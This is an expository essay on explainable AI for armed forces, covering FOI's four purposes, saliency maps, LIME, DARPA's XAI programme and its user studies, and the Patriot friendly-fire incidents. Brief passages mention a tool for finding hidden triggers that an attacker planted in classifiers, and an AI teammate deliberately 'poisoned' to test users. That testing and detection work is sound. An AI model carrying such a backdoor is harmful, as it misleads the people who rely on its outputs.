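# Why armed forces want explanations from AI, and how far current methods provide them

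## Why armed forces ask for explanations of neural networks

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to give people correct and usable reasons for what an AI system does. Armed forces are interested in it because many military uses of AI, from finding sea mines to spotting intruders on a computer network, rely on deep neural networks, which learn a task from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A deep neural network can be accurate and still be a black box, meaning that its users can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between.

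In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Linus Luotsinen and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) gave four reasons why a military organisation would want explanations of neural networks. They judged that the methods available at the time served mainly one of the four.

### From pixels to an answer

A neuron in a neural network is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 0.5 and 0.8 and weights 2 and −1, the sum is 0.2, so the neuron outputs 0.2. If the second weight were −2, the sum would be −0.6 and the neuron would output zero. *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, a paper for NATO by Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues, describes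 a deep network as a long series of layers, each with many such neurons side by side.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies an image classifier that is small by current standards but works on the same principle as current ones. The network takes in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels as a grid of numbers, transforms it through eight layers, and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 kinds of object. In training, software gives the network a labelled picture, measures how far the output is from the right label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Zeiler and Fergus trained the network on 1.3 million pictures, going through the full set 70 times, which took about twelve days on one graphics processor.

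A deep network learns its features during training, so nobody chooses what its middle layers respond to. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that engineers using older methods designed the features by hand, such as an edge detector or a colour histogram, and a person could retrace a decision in those terms. In a deep network, one weight in the fifth layer might be 0.03, and it multiplies a quantity that has no name, which the network computed from thousands of other unnamed quantities. A print-out of all the parameters would describe the calculation exactly but give no reason for the answer, because a reason has to be in terms the reader knows, such as hull, mast or wake.

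Researchers can partly see what the features inside a neural network respond to. Zeiler and Fergus projected the activity of single features back into pixels and found corners in the second layer, textures in the third, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. But in one of their test pictures, of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature responded to the lettering on the car, while the network's answer depended most on the wheel. So even a feature with an obvious meaning may not be what the decision depended on.

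### Four people who want a reason

FOI's four reasons belong to different people, and the military uses that Svenmarck and colleagues describe supply a case for each.

An operator needs an accurate mental model of an AI system, which is an understanding good enough to predict what the system will do and when it will fail. In mine hunting, an underwater drone surveys the seabed with sonar, and a neural network sorts mines from rocks and scrap. In one study with dummy mines, the network detected more of them than a traditional classifier did, with fewer false alarms. The operator still has to know on which kinds of seabed the network is likely to be wrong. The 2025 review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites evidence that people with better mental models perform better when working with an AI system.

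Specialists in tactics want to learn from the machine. Svenmarck and colleagues expect researchers to rehearse attacks on computer networks with deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. If such a program finds a way in that no human tester had tried, defenders can record its moves, but to close that hole and others like it, they must understand why the moves worked.

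Commanders and their legal advisers have to keep the use of AI within national and international law. For example, ship-monitoring software learns normal traffic patterns and flags vessels that depart from them by loitering, crossing sea lanes or moving against the flow of traffic. Both a smuggler and a fishing boat in trouble may move in these ways. A commander considering force against a flagged vessel has to know why the software flagged it, since odd movement alone does not make a ship a lawful target.

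Developers can use explanations to find flaws before a system goes into service. Some train network intrusion detectors on simulated traffic because real traffic is sensitive and hard to label, but the simulation is often not realistic enough. A detector could come to rely on a quirk of the simulator, pass every test on simulated data, and fail on a real network. An explanation that exposed the quirk would let the developer remove it.

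Armed forces outside Sweden also want explanations. Mohan (2022) reports in *Managing Expectations* that the British Ministry of Defence made "understanding" one of its principles for the ethical use of AI in 2022, and that the Indian Navy called for papers on the subject in 2020. The Indian argument was that senior officers will not adopt a technology whose recommendations they do not trust. This differs somewhat from FOI's list, because FOI's operator also needs to know when to refuse advice. An explanation that makes officers accept more advice helps the navy only when the advice is good.

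Luotsinen and colleagues found the techniques useful primarily during development, for identifying bugs. They reached no finding either way on the other three purposes, and said that more research was needed before anyone could conclude that the techniques helped there too. Later accounts that treat the matter as settled in 2019 therefore go further than FOI did.

### How explanations are made

One option is to avoid the black box and use a model simple enough to read. A rule list, for instance, is a chain of if-then statements that a person can follow from top to bottom. Svenmarck and colleagues cite one that estimates stroke risk about as well as less readable methods. A readable model may lose little accuracy when each input already has a meaning, such as a patient's age or a ship's speed. Images and sonar are harder, because a single pixel or echo means nothing by itself. Luotsinen and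 colleagues concentrated on deep learning because the processes involved are often too complex for interpretable models. A model in a readable format can also be hard to understand. Svenmarck and colleagues describe decision trees as hard or even impossible to interpret on toy problems, although a person can inspect every branch.

The other techniques leave the network as it is and explain it afterwards. The most familiar result is a saliency map, a copy of the image with the influential areas highlighted. It is a kind of attribution, an explanation that scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. If the score for a class were a weighted sum, $S = \sum_i w_i x_i$, pixel $i$ would contribute $w_i x_i$. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, so software computes the gradient $\partial S / \partial x_i$, which is how fast the score would change if that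 pixel became slightly brighter, and draws the result as a heat map. This is quick, but Aysel and colleagues add that the maps are often blurred and that small changes to the input can alter them. Svenmarck and colleagues note that a map may highlight the hidden part of an object instead of the visible part.

Zeiler and Fergus used a cruder method that needs no calculus. They slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the network's output at each position. One picture showed a pomeranian, a small dog, with a ball. For most positions of the square, the answer stayed "pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the answer became "tennis ball".

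Here is an example, with invented figures, of what this kind of test can miss. Two networks each give a picture a score of 0.90 for "patrol boat". A tester then covers the hull and the wake, first separately and then together.

| Parts left visible | Score, network A | Score, network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hull and wake | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wake only | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Hull only | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

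With network A, covering the hull lowers the score by 0.30 and covering the wake lowers it by 0.50. This should worry a developer, because the network relies more on disturbed water than on the boat and might miss a boat at anchor. With network B, covering either part alone does not change the score, but covering both makes it collapse. A map made by covering one part at a time would therefore be blank. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports the same difficulty with decision trees, where changing a single feature often had no effect on the prediction.

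Their own method, LIME (for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), varies many parts at once. The software divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and has the network score every copy. It then fits a simple model to those scores, usually a weighted sum over a few patches, and counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that makes this total as small as possible:

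$$\sum_{z} k(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2 + C(g)$$

Here $z$ runs over the altered copies, $f(z)$ is the network's score for a copy, $g(z)$ is the simple model's score for the same copy, $k(z)$ is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original, and $C(g)$ is a penalty for complexity.

If we count the four rows of the table equally and ignore the penalty, LIME fits network A exactly with 0.10, plus 0.30 if the hull is visible, plus 0.50 if the wake is. For network B, the best weighted sum is 0.30 plus 0.40 for each visible part. LIME therefore credits both parts, but the formula misses each of the four true scores by 0.20 because no weighted sum can express the rule that either part is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a network may be too irregular, even close to one input, for any simple model to fit, and they suggest showing users how good the fit is.

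The experiment that made LIME famous concerned a problem developers face, deciding whether to trust a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw the LIME explanations, which highlighted the background, 3 trusted it. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The students had taken a course in machine learning, and each answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, so a second look may account for a little of the change.

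A companion test used people without that training. A classifier of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity scored 94% on held-out posts, partly by relying on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. It scored only 57.3% on new web pages about the same subjects. Crowd workers then marked words in the LIME explanations that they thought were irrelevant. After three rounds, which took each chain of workers under eleven minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on those pages. An explanation can therefore let a non-expert repair a model when the flaw lies in plain English words, but few people could do the same with sonar texture.

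A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. Software finds one by altering or removing features until the output changes, with a preference for small changes. Such explanations suit the way people ask questions. Svenmarck and colleagues, drawing on Miller's review of social science, note that people want to know why the system recommended one option instead of another, and expect one or two causes, not all of them. An analyst with an intrusion alert might learn that a shorter connection would have raised no alarm. Other changes might also have prevented the alarm, but a search that stops at the first one will miss them.

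Explanations in words are the easiest to read. One way to produce them is to train a second program on explanations written by people, then have it write a sentence about each of the neural network's decisions. The second program learns what a good explanation sounds like, so its sentences may not describe how the network reached its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use this method as their example of an explanation with no guarantee of being true to the model.

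### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They warn that where an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. If a commander receives a fluent account of why a vessel looked hostile, and that account has nothing to do with the model's calculation, the commander is worse off than with no account, because without one they would at least know to look for other evidence.

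Asking users for their opinion does not detect the problem. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones. Tests that alter the model work better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a 2018 check in which researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers and run the explanation method again. If the output stays the same, the method was not describing the network. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models small enough that they knew which features mattered, and it recovered more than 90% of those features.

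Nobody has such an answer key for a large network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open problem because researchers have to measure it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions vary with the task and the model. They also cannot infer faithfulness from other signs that a model is working well. In the image experiments of *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), one training technique could make classifiers rely more on the foreground and hold up better when a misleading shortcut in the pictures changed, while their explanations scored worse on fidelity. A developer could therefore improve a model while making its explanations less accurate.

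An explanation's scope matters as much as its accuracy. LIME and saliency maps give local explanations, which cover one decision, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over the whole range of inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that a feature can matter in one case and hardly at all overall, and they offer a procedure for picking a few varied cases to represent the rest. Aysel and colleagues criticise LIME for not showing how far from the original input its explanation still holds. A local explanation at least suits the commander with one flagged vessel. The mine-hunting operator needs to predict how the system will behave on the next stretch of seabed, and would have to piece that together from many separate maps. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a test close to what the operator needs, in which researchers check whether people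 who have read an explanation can predict what the model will do.

### FOI's verdict in 2026

A serious recent criticism is that these tools don't distinguish correlation from cause. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a loan model for which LIME marks "age" as important. Age may have no effect on whether people repay. It may not even correlate with repayment, because the model could be using it only to remove noise from another variable. A sonar classifier might do the same. The brightness of the sand doesn't indicate whether a mine is present, but the network could subtract it to measure the strength of an echo. The map would then highlight bare sand, and an operator would draw the wrong conclusion.

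Part of the charge seems too strong. Greying out a patch and scoring the picture again is an experiment on the network, and a drop in the score shows that the patch affected the output, even if the altered picture looks unnatural. The drop isn't evidence about actual boats or borrowers. Afroogh and colleagues themselves write that XAI by default "explains the model, not the world". *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) imagines two models that both predict reliably and have perfectly faithful explanations, though only one works the way the real phenomenon does. Measuring reliability and faithfulness would not reveal which one it is.

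This largely explains FOI's verdict. A developer asks about the model, and can test the answer by removing the suspect cue and running the model again. The tactician wants to know what works against an enemy, but a faithful account of a program trained in a simulator covers only what worked in the simulator. The commander wants to know what the vessel is. Even with better attribution, both would need evidence from outside the model to answer their questions.

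Later work broadly supports the verdict. Afroogh and colleagues find that the methods have mostly benefited developers, who were not the main intended audience of the XAI programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Even developers may have benefited less than this suggests. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper, counts them among the groups on whom after-the-fact tools have had limited impact. In defence, *From transparency to trust* describes a doctoral project that is now examining how explanations of object detection could support justified trust. The project starts from the premise that the practical contribution of such explanations is still limited.

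There is little evidence on FOI's other three purposes, largely because few researchers have gathered any. In 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that researchers check whether explainable systems meet their designers' specifications far more often than whether they are effective in use. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainability but could identify only 128, or 0.7%, that had tested explanations on people. They searched for keywords in titles and abstracts, so they surely missed some. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in five involved real users. Many of the 128 papers recruited college students, although the intended users of such tools include pilots, doctors and security specialists.

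## DARPA's programme on explainable AI, 2017 to 2021

DARPA built its XAI programme around tests on people, which most research on explainability leaves out. The agency called for proposals in August 2016, and the research ran from May 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha count a system as explainable if it can explain its rationale to a user, characterise its own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. They had in mind an end user who has to act on what the system recommends or does, so the programme addressed the needs of the operator FOI describes.

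The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analysis, software sifts large amounts of video, images and text and recommends items to an intelligence analyst, who decides which to report as evidence and which to pursue further. Such software often raises false alarms, and it can perform worse as incoming data differ more from the data it learned from. In autonomy, an operator sends a drone or other vehicle on a series of missions, reviews how it behaved, and decides which tasks to give it next. Eleven teams built explainable systems: five for data analysis, three for autonomy and three for both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the US Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

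DARPA began by assuming that more accurate models are harder to explain, with deep networks the most accurate and decision trees the easiest to explain. Some of the teams it funded tried to make deep networks learn features that people could understand, and others tried to make readable models more accurate. A third group fitted a simpler model to a network's behaviour without changing the network, as LIME does.

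Gunning and Aha wanted to know whether users were satisfied with an explanation, how accurate their mental model of the system became, how well they did their task, and whether they trusted the system only when it deserved trust. A user may like an explanation but learn nothing from it, or learn a lot about the system and still do the task no better. To isolate the effect of the explanations, teams were to compare people who used a system with explanations against people who used the same system without them.

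DARPA planned to test every team on shared problems, but decided it would learn more by letting them work on many different ones. This makes it hard to say whose method was best. The psychology team also set out to build a computational model of explanation, but produced only a descriptive one. A computational model might have let designers estimate in advance which explanations would help. Without one, they have to run a new user study each time.

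### What 12,700 participants showed

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided some 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 worked through it alone, for instance on Amazon's crowd-work platform. Matt Turek, who had managed the programme since 2019, summed up the results in *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021).

Users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions. That is weak evidence of usefulness, since people also trust placebo explanations. Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for them to matter. In a demonstration, for example, someone who can already see that a picture shows a truck gains nothing from a heat map of the truck. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and they were particularly valuable in edge cases, the unusual inputs near the limits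 of what a system can handle. But reading them took mental effort, which could make people perform worse.

These findings pose a problem for military use, because operators stand to gain most from an explanation when a case is strange and the system may be wrong, which is often when they have the least time to read one. Turek's summary gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how large the gains were or how hard a task has to be before explanations help.

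Some of the successes Turek lists did serve developers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used explanation software to compare the evidence behind a classifier's decision with the evidence it had relied on in training, which let them correct some of its mistakes. On pictures of similar-looking aircraft, accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.9%, a small gain but some evidence against the assumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for examining classifiers in which an attacker may have planted a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers. As of September 2020, a person using this tool did better than automated detectors alone.

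Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested explanation by example on radiologists. Their software looked for collapsed lungs in medical images and explained each decision by showing examples of what it had learned. The radiologists were better at predicting the software's answer than at predicting whether the patient had a collapsed lung. They had therefore formed a decent mental model of the software, as DARPA intended, but a doctor mainly wants to know about the patient.

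### Reward decomposition

The team at Oregon State University looked more closely at what people learn from an explanation. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), the team built its own strategy game, because commercial games offer so many possible moves that each participant might have paid attention to different decisions. A reinforcement learning agent controls a tank in the middle of four quadrants and has to attack something in one of them each turn. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage. On its first move in the experiment, it got 21 points for damaging its target and 100 for destroying it.

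An agent of this type learns a number, $Q(s,a)$, for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The number estimates how many points the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action, with later points counting for less. The agent picks the action with the highest number. Comparing two of these numbers shows which action the agent rates higher and by how much, but not why.

Reward decomposition splits the number up according to where the points come from. The programmers name the types of reward before training, and the agent learns a separate estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ for each type $c$. The overall value is the sum of these estimates:

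$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Anderson and colleagues used six types, covering damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities, and gave each type its own neural network. The following example uses invented figures and omits three types, which are zero for both actions.

| Points the agent expects from | Attack the weak fort | Attack the strong fort |
|---|---|---|
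| Damage to enemy forts | 60 | 90 |
| Destruction of enemy forts | 100 | 40 |
| Damage to friendly forts | −20 | −70 |
| Total, $Q(s,a)$ | 140 | 60 |

The agent attacks the weak fort because its total is higher, at 140 against 60. A user who saw only the totals might think the agent prefers weak targets. With the separate rows, which participants saw as bars, the user can work out that the danger to friendly forts matters a lot. Without the row for that danger, the totals would be 160 and 130, and the weak fort's lead would shrink from 80 points to 30.

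The bars add up exactly to the number on which the agent acts, which is an advantage over LIME, whose simple model only approximates the network. But each bar comes from a neural network that is still a black box. The user can see that the agent expects to lose 70 points through damage to friends, but cannot tell from the bar what led to that estimate. The developer also has to build the method in before training, so it does not work on an agent already trained without it.

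Anderson and colleagues added saliency maps to show which objects affected each bar. Their software changed one property of an object at a time, for example by removing a tank, turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30%, and measured how much the bar changed. The larger the change, the brighter the object appeared on the map.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State, none of whom was majoring in computer science or had taken a course in AI. Of these, 97 had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games. One group saw only the game and the agent's moves, a second also saw the saliency maps, a third saw the reward bars instead of the maps, and a fourth saw both. At each of the same 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group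 received. At the end they described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers marked these descriptions against four basic concepts, worth 25% each, with small adjustments for extra insights and for errors.

People who saw both the maps and the bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw no explanation (p = .005, which means that if the explanations made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 200 experiments). People who saw only the maps or only the bars did not do significantly better. But when Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen bars with everyone who had not, the bars made a significant difference (p = .012). The same comparison for the maps fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .086).

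Participants seem to have learned different things from the two kinds of explanation. Of the 46 who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen the maps. The second result is weaker than it looks, because about half of all participants saw the maps.

Eight people found a flaw in the agent, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The agent appeared to attack friends only when it had no other option, yet its bars often showed heavy expected losses from hitting friends, even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues called this "paranoia" and traced it to the training. Over 30,000 practice games, the agent explored by making some moves at random, 90% at first and 10% by the end. Some of these moves hit friends. Its learning rule estimated the points it would score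 if it kept making some moves at random. The random moves stopped after training, but the estimates still included the losses they had caused.

This result is encouraging for FOI's fourth purpose, finding flaws before fielding. The agent's play looked sound, so a tester who watched only its moves would probably have missed the flaw, and the people who spotted it knew nothing about machine learning. The bars are less reassuring as a method of inspection, since about seven in eight of the people who saw them did not report the flaw.

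Results were much worse for prediction than for description. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and no group improved with practice. At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, which left little room for explanations to help. At a few others, where the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, every group scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Everyone who had seen only reward bars got one of these wrong, apparently because the choice depended on the priority the agent gave to its own health, which the saliency maps would have highlighted. At another decision, 77% of all participants failed to predict that the agent would attack an enemy elsewhere and leave a friend in danger.

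Extra information sometimes made predictions worse. At three decisions, participants with both kinds of explanation predicted least accurately and those with none did best. At one of these, participants without explanations could correctly guess that the agent would attack the enemy in the poorest health, while a participant with both kinds tried to rank the factors by importance and chose the wrong quadrant. At every decision, using both kinds together also added more time than the sum of what each kind added alone. The group with both kinds ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three groups combined, although participants had eight minutes for most decisions, which an operator in combat would rarely have.

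The experiment is a limited guide to military systems. Anderson and colleagues deliberately simplified the game, and they acknowledge that 14 decisions may have been too few for people to learn how the agent behaves. Still, I expect a real drone to be harder to predict, because it would have more options and its operator would have less time.

### A procedure for using explanations

In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (2021), Dodge, Anderson and colleagues on the Oregon State team then suspected that people could not form a coherent mental model of the agent because the agent had no coherent model itself. Their new agent played a cut-down version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. It learned to predict the state of the game 30 seconds ahead and chose its moves by searching a tree of possible futures, and this tree served as the explanation.

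Eleven people who could explore the tree made 48 remarks in which they used the explanation to comment on the agent's reasoning. Eleven others, who saw only the options one step ahead, made 20. Part of this difference may be because a tree gives people more to talk about, but ten of the eleven people in the tree group made at least one such remark, compared with five in the other group.

Researchers got clearer evidence when they changed what users did with the explanations. The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s so that soldiers could learn from an exercise by going over what was supposed to happen, what happened, and why. Dodge and colleagues adapted this into a set of questions about an AI agent. Before watching a stretch of the game, the user writes down what should happen. Afterwards the user records what happened and why, looks at the explanation, and suggests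 what the agent should have done differently.

The team tested this procedure on experienced players with no background in AI, who had to find flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some followed the procedure. Those who did filed 13.2 problem reports on average, against 6.3 for the others (p < .0001). They also found more of the ten flaws the researchers were looking for, and a larger share of their reports was correct. Because the procedure takes time, it suits testing and training, and it remains unclear what an explanation can do for an operator in the middle of a mission.

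### The agent that had memorised its game

Some agents may have no reasons that a user would recognise. Charles River Analytics, a research company in Massachusetts, met this problem during a four-year DARPA contract worth nearly $8 million. Charles River Analytics' *CAMEL* describes the project, whose name comes from "Causal Models to Explain Learning". The team's early subjects included an agent that played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player colours in the lines of a grid by moving along them while avoiding enemies.

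The agent seemed to play well, but the team could not get sensible explanations from it, such as that it turned left to escape an approaching enemy. According to the project's retrospective, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), the agent had memorised its game. An Atari game can unfold identically whenever the player makes the same moves, so an agent can score highly by repeating a route that worked before, without learning that enemies are dangerous. A faithful explanation of such a turn would be that the agent always turns left at that point.

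A plausible but wrong explanation would have been easy to produce, because in a game full of enemies there is often one near the agent. Changing the game can expose the error by showing whether the agent's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen of the University of Massachusetts, one of Charles River's partners in the project, ran this kind of test on saliency maps and published the results in 2020 in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*.

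Atrey and colleagues challenged the habit of inferring an agent's strategy from the bright areas on a saliency map. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and saliency maps often highlight a gap in the wall. Many readers would conclude that the agent has learned to aim for the gap to get the ball behind the wall. Atrey and colleagues tested such conclusions in versions of Atari games that let them rearrange the scene. If the agent understood gaps in general, the bright area should have moved with the gap when they shifted or mirrored the bricks, but it did not do so consistently.

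Atrey and colleagues also looked at the game Amidar, where saliency maps highlight enemies, which suggests that the agent watches them to keep its distance. They found little relation between how close an enemy was and how brightly the map showed it. The maps could still be accurate about which pixels affected the agent's output, but inferring the agent's plan from those pixels requires a further experiment. They therefore recommended using saliency maps only as a source of hypotheses.

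Participants in the Oregon State study described the agent better when they had maps as well as bars, and the researchers marked those descriptions against what they knew of the agent. If a military system's developers don't know what it has learned, nobody could mark users' descriptions of it. A user might come away with a detailed and confident account of a strategy that the system doesn't have.

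### Playing StarCraft II with an AI teammate

Charles River later used StarCraft II to study the question that matters most to an operator, whether explanations help a person and an AI perform better together. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a page from the software library that came out of the DARPA programme, describes the set-up. The player defends a base with a squad of marines and can either command the squad or hand control to the AI. After each episode, the player receives counterfactual explanations of what the AI did. One explanation might be that the AI would have moved to a different location if there had been more than two enemies in the top half of the screen.

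To produce these statements, the software first converts the game's raw data into quantities a player can understand, such as the number of enemies in the top half. A probability model trained on several hundred episodes then predicts the AI's action from these quantities. Finally, the software searches the quantities for a counterfactual and puts it into a sentence.

The model was over 99% accurate on data that the team had kept out of training, but a model can predict actions well and still get counterfactuals wrong. Suppose large groups of enemies nearly always attack from the top. A model could then predict the AI's moves from either the size of the group or its direction, even if the AI responds to only one of them. A counterfactual explanation changes one and keeps the other fixed, and the training episodes would contain few such cases. To check the explanation, someone would have to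 set up the altered scene and run the AI in it.

The researchers deliberately "poisoned" the AI teammate so that it performed badly in some situations. This was a good choice, because if an AI performs well everywhere, any explanation that increases trust will look helpful. In this study, a player who simply trusted the AI more would do worse in the situations where it was unreliable.

Charles River reports that the explanations passed this test. Participants formed more accurate mental models of the AI, followed its recommendations where it performed well but not where it performed badly, and achieved higher scores. This appears to be the programme's best evidence that explanations can do what FOI's operator needs. But neither the company's summaries nor *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* gives the number of participants or the size of the improvements, and the paper refers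 readers elsewhere for the full findings. The company was also testing its own product. I would take seriously the finding that explanations helped, but draw no conclusions about how much.

The retrospective also found that people formed wildly wrong mental models of the AI, which were often hard to correct. A single explanation in the middle of a mission may therefore come too late. In Charles River Analytics' *From Tools to Trusted Teammates*, the project's leader, Jeff Druce, recommends that commanders and others use the explanations while training with an AI, so that they learn in advance when they can trust it.

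Charles River's other experiments were less demanding. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave users a graphical summary of how an agent was performing in the current game state, an estimate of how it would do in similar situations, and a written interpretation. Users' trust and acceptance rose significantly. In a test with 22 people and pedestrian-recognition software, explanations again raised trust and acceptance, but participants did not get better at predicting what the software would do. That combination should worry a buyer, because it leaves users more willing to follow a system but no better at knowing when it will fail.

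After *CAMEL*, the US Navy awarded Charles River Analytics $3 million for a similar project to make reinforcement learning agents understandable to the people who would team up with them. It again used small StarCraft II games for demonstrations.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), a separate StarCraft II study, tested mental models more strictly. Its 120 participants saw explanations of an agent's behaviour and then predicted its next action in eight tasks. Four tasks used a chain of causes the participants had already seen, with different numbers. The other four required them to combine parts of different chains, so remembering an earlier answer was not enough. Participants predicted better with explanations that traced causes than with two other kinds. Poor prediction is therefore not inevitable, at least when the agent's behaviour follows chains of cause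 and effect that can be described briefly.

### Later work on measuring mental models

The game agents of the DARPA years are primitive by 2026 standards, but researchers still have trouble measuring what a person has understood about an AI system. Part of the difficulty at Oregon State may have come from the scoring, which marked each prediction right or wrong, however close it was. If the agent rated two moves almost equally, someone who guessed the slightly lower-rated one got the same mark as someone who guessed a move it rated very low.

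Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value* (2025), tried out a graded measure that Koujalgi and colleagues had proposed the year before. It takes the value that the agent gives to its own move and subtracts the value that it gives to the participant's guess:

$$\text{error} = \left|\,V(\text{agent's move}) - V(\text{participant's guess})\,\right|$$

The game was an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. A move's value was the agent's estimate of its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, in percentage points. If the agent's move is worth 40, guessing a move worth 38 gives an error of 2 and guessing one worth −10 gives an error of 50, whereas the older scoring counts both guesses as equally wrong.

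The study compared two versions of the explanations; 34 people used the original and 35 used a redesign. An earlier report on the study, *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (2024), found that the redesign significantly improved people's mental models but not their predictions, a similar result to the one at Oregon State five years before. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a noticeable difference between the versions in one of 17 prediction tasks. The graded measure showed a noticeable difference in six, although Hamid and colleagues identified these by looking at charts of the errors.

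The reason was a popular new feature that listed the agent's five best moves on its previous turn. In three of the six tasks, the game continued along the same lines and the list was a good guide to the next move. In the other three, the latest move had changed the course of the game, so the list was out of date. People who had seen it then wrongly chose one of the listed moves significantly more often than people who had not. This may be worse for an operator than an explanation with no effect, because the operator learns to trust it in routine conditions and is misled when the situation changes. An average over all 17 tasks could easily hide the problem, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others.

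Other researchers have continued to develop the after-action review. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) presents a tool for people who work with an AI teammate in the video game Minecraft. After a mission, the user can replay it from either team member's viewpoint and ask GPT-4, a language model, about the AI. This makes it much easier to ask why the teammate did something. But GPT-4 is a different model from the one whose behaviour it explains, so its answers may not be faithful.

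Cau (2025) describes the wider evidence as inconclusive on whether explanations make people more accurate or less inclined to rely too much on AI. Cau adds that studies of people who make decisions with AI rarely measure mental effort during the task. Turek had named that effort as an obstacle in 2021, and it is hard to see how to design explanations for a busy operator without knowing how much effort they require.

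## Operators, analysts and officers who receive machine advice

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had classified as missiles. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq.

Patriot's computer classified objects on its radar using rules that engineers had written. The rules considered such things as an object's flight path and whether it replied to an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer. The Tornado was descending and gave no reply, probably because its equipment had lost power, and the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004,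 considered the rules much too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. It wanted tighter rules based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the board, their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and included little on how to recognise a false alarm. They also had no link to their headquarters, because the communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

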